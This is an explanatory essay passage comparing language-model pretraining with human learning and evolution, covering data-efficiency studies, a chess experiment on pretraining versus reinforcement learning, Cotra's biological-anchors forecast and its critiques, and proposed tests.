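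Animals, unlike language models, can increase brain size more easily than data. In the discussion below Cotra's update, one commenter points out that an animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, both nearly impossible. Brains may therefore be much larger than they would be if data were easy to get. An adult has roughly half a million connections for every word they have ever heard, whereas Chinchilla has one weight for every 20 tokens. Another commenter replied that the larger, faster learner is still more intelligent in any useful sense, even if a small network with more training time ends up with the same skills, and Chollet would presumably agree with this reply.

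### Training with a fixed amount of text

The same commenters worried that developers would run out of text. One cited an estimate of 3.2 trillion publicly available tokens, less than the median of 22 trillion data points that Cotra's forecast required. DeepSeek has since used 33 trillion tokens, so the estimate was too low or developers found other sources. But computing power is still growing faster than the supply of text, so some researchers have asked how much a network could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation.

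Kim and colleagues took this approach in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), using just 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. Enlarging the network and repeating the text eventually made the results worse, because the network memorized the text. The team fixed this by raising weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero and so discourages memorization, to about 30 times the usual setting. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. They projected that their baseline would need 5.2 times as much text to match the combined effect of these changes. A single, smaller network trained to imitate the group kept most of the benefit of averaging.

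How much this narrows the gap with humans depends on which model is compared with which person. A fivefold reduction in training text would lower GPT-2's ratio to a 13-year-old from 80 to about 15, but Llama 3's ratio to an adult would still be more than 14,000. The method also goes through the text many times, in several networks, so much of the reduction would disappear under Chollet's formula, which counts rereading.

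*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a more radical change. Its hypothesis is that current models absorb detail well, while brains sacrifice detail for general rules. Gwern would train a network with trillions of weights on a small, varied and carefully filtered collection of text, for relatively few steps, with an unusually high learning rate (the size of each change to the weights). The large steps would push the network out of solutions that depend on memorizing until it reached one that generalizes as people do. It would perform poorly until near the end of training and remember little of its training text.

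This would explain why a person can rarely recite a page after reading it once, while GPT-3 could sometimes memorize whole pages from a single pass. Gwern suggests that people forget more and generalize better for the same reason. But Gwern presents the proposal as speculation, and it can be right only if the scaling formula fails for very large networks, since the formula allows them only a modest saving. If the proposal were right, the experience reading would be more plausible, because the gap between people and today's models would come largely from how developers train networks and less from anything evolution supplied.

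### How good the starting model has to be

The prior-knowledge reading makes a claim about what happens after pretraining, and loss curves can't test it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by separately varying the amounts of pretraining and later reinforcement learning. They used chess because a full set of such experiments with large language models would be far too expensive.

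The networks had 5 million to a billion weights and were pretrained on chess games that people had played online, up to about 52 billion tokens. Each move was written as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. The networks then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they practised on chess puzzles, and the training algorithm rewarded them only if every move in the solution was right.

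A network with random weights would learn almost nothing from the last stage of training. If it picked tokens at random, it would find a given move about once in 43 million tries ($81^4$), and most solutions need more than one move. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but language offers far more possible actions than a chessboard. Shen and colleagues say that developers can't do without a prior, so the question is how good it has to be.

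They found that reinforcement learning brought only limited gains when it started from a weakly pretrained network, and concluded that it needs enough pretraining to be effective. Networks with lower loss after pretraining did better after any given amount of reinforcement learning, and the relationship was almost perfect when there was a lot of it (a rank correlation of 0.99). Loss was a weaker predictor of how well the same networks solved puzzles before reinforcement learning. So part of the benefit of pretraining appeared only after further learning.

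Networks with more pretraining also improved faster. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score by a roughly constant amount, and that amount grew with the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84). The size of the network mattered less. The researchers saw the same pattern when they pretrained a language model with a billion weights on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and then trained it on mathematics problems.

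The best split of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning changed as the total budget grew. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning is wasted on a weak network. For networks with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget increased. Shen and colleagues extrapolate from their fitted law to estimate a best share of about 20% for networks with 50 million weights and 28% for networks with 680 million.

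This is the best evidence so far that more pretraining makes a network learn faster later, and on the prior reading, that is the purpose of pretraining. But the later task was also chess, and although the researchers kept the puzzle positions out of the pretraining games, a network trained on billions of moves has already learned how the pieces work and which attacks tend to succeed. Someone who holds the experience reading could say that the better networks had simply learned more of the later task during pretraining.

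On easy puzzles in the same study, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the network already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the network's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. When the larger networks had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning barely improved their chance of solving it at least once, and more pretraining often helped more. Pretraining seems to have determined much of what the networks could find, and reinforcement learning made them more likely to find it on the first try.

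### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of the time. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a system, so she based her estimates on the biological development of human intelligence. The answer depends on whether pretraining corresponds to a childhood or to the whole of evolution.

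The lifetime anchor counts a childhood. If a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second and takes a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach its peak, the total is

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Cotra raised this figure by a factor of about 1,000, partly because models were already using far more data than people. She counted GPT-3's training text as about 100 lifetimes. That count generously assumes a person who reads day and night for 32 years, and using Patel's estimate of the words an adult has actually encountered would raise it to about 1,500. She also noted that babies may be born with "baked-in priors" about faces, objects and language, which developers would have to supply. She then ruled out amounts of compute so small that companies could already afford them, which moved the median to $10^{28}$.

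The evolution anchor counts everything since the first neurons, some $10^{16}$ seconds ago. Most animals in that time were tiny, so Cotra assumed $10^{21}$ of them alive at once, each doing about as much computation as a nematode worm:

$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41} \text{ operations}$$

The genome anchor lies between these two. It treats evolution as a search for a compact set of instructions that builds a good learner, and assumes that a model needs only as many adjustable weights as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. But testing a change to the instructions requires simulating a learner as it matures, so each data point is one to 32 years of simulated experience. The total is about $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations.

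Three more hypotheses assume a network somewhat more powerful than a brain and use scaling laws to estimate how much training data it would need. They differ in the horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for learning a profession.

| Hypothesis | Median computation (operations) | Weight |
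|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Network with a short horizon (around half a minute) | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Network with a medium horizon (around nine hours) | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Network with a long horizon (around a year) | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

If training a model is like a person's learning, and developers can match the brain's efficiency, the compute required should be near the top of the table. If training also has to reproduce what evolution contributed, the requirement could be anywhere in the table. Treating pretraining as prior knowledge makes models look like better learners, but it leads to a later forecast, because what took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce may take a lot of compute to reproduce.

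Cotra put 35% on the three hypotheses (genome, long horizon and evolution) in which training has to produce an ability that evolution selected for, such as learning new skills from little data. She doubted that a childhood's worth of computation would be enough, because companies could already have afforded it and would have had every reason to try. She also doubted that training would need as much computation as evolution used. By her estimates, training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took less computation than evolution used in a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish.

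The genome anchor had a similar problem. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so a model with the learning ability of a mouse should have cost only about $2 million to train. But as of 2020, researchers had tried and failed to build a model that could learn a complicated new game within minutes.

The date estimate combined the weights with forecasts of how fast computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarizes the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

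### How the forecast has held up

The date now looks much too late to most forecasters, mainly because Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, an error unrelated to brains. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her assumptions with data collected by Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective computation, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 700. She was close on spending and hardware prices, but she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became 200% more efficient.

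Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image recognition, where researchers had already made most of the easy improvements. Crox put the newer numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, and got a date of 2030.

Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The medians for the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude. Getting from one to the other would take 23 years at Cotra's growth rate and under 13 at the measured rate. Alexander notes that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

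*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) replies that this is a poor defense. If a method produces absurd estimates in both directions, their canceling out is no reason to trust the ones in between. The essay cites the nematodes as a warning sign, because the computation inside individual worms had no bearing on how people evolved. It also argues that estimating the computation required was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

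The criticism of the averaging is fair, but the evidence doesn't fully support the charge about the requirement. The data that Crox used show that available computation grew faster than Cotra expected, but they can't show how much a transformative system requires until someone has trained one. Llama 3 provides some evidence about the bottom of the range. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the 70-billion-weight version took about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, six times the unadjusted lifetime figure, and nobody considers it transformative. Either a brain gets more out of each operation than the methods of 2024 did, or it starts with a great deal that Llama had to learn. Choosing between these explanations is the dispute about pretraining again, and the anchors can't settle it.

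Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) kept the structure of the bio anchors model but changed the weights. It raised the lifetime anchor to 10%, cut the genome anchor to 1% and the evolution anchor to between 3% and 5%, and gave more weight overall to the hypotheses that require less compute. Hobbhahn also assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5.

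Cotra's 2022 update moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040. She still thought that training a model to master hard new skills quickly would probably take a lot of compute, and she had seen little evidence of a way to do it with less. She gave little weight to models learning from examples in a prompt, because people also pick up such patterns almost instantly. But she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need to master new skills quickly. A model that learned poorly by human standards might still speed up progress enough by itself if it could do most of the work of AI research, using skills close to those it had practised in training.

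Recent forecasts rely less on biology. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Model estimates the computation needed to automate programming from the length of the coding tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. A forecaster who extrapolates from performance doesn't have to decide whether pretraining resembles a childhood or evolution. Such forecasts can still be wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that her predictions about software engineering from that January already felt "much too conservative" about a month later.

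### Observations that would favor each reading

The most useful experiment would be to train copies of one network, saved at different points in its pretraining, on a task unlike anything in the text, and count how many examples each copy needs to reach the same score. On the prior reading, later copies should need fewer examples. On the experience reading, they should need about as many as earlier copies, because extra text should help only where it overlaps with the task.

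No existing result quite does this. OpenAI's few-shot curves for GPT-3 compare models of different sizes, not different amounts of pretraining text. Shen and colleagues varied the number of tokens, but with a familiar task. An easy next step would be to teach their chess networks a different board game. If the networks that had seen more chess learned the new game faster, and the advantage didn't depend on how much the games had in common, pretraining would have made them better learners.

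The shape of the curve would also matter. Suppose models learned new tasks faster as pretraining grew to one trillion tokens, then got no faster over the next 30 trillion, even though the loss kept falling. The first trillion tokens would have played a role similar to evolution's, and the rest would mostly have added knowledge. The mixed reading currently has no estimate of where pretraining shifts from one role to the other, and this result would provide one. The estimate would probably vary with the kind of task.

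Training a network on about as much language as a child hears could also provide evidence. If a network trained from random weights on 100 million words, without hundreds of repetitions, used language as well as a 13-year-old, it would show that networks don't need trillions of tokens as an inheritance. It would also suggest that ordinary pretraining uses so many because its method is inefficient. If networks reached that level only when they started with a prior from another source, such as artificial languages or an inherited wiring diagram, that would support the idea that people start with one too. Sutskever's view that people have a better general learning method predicts the first outcome, provided researchers can discover the method.
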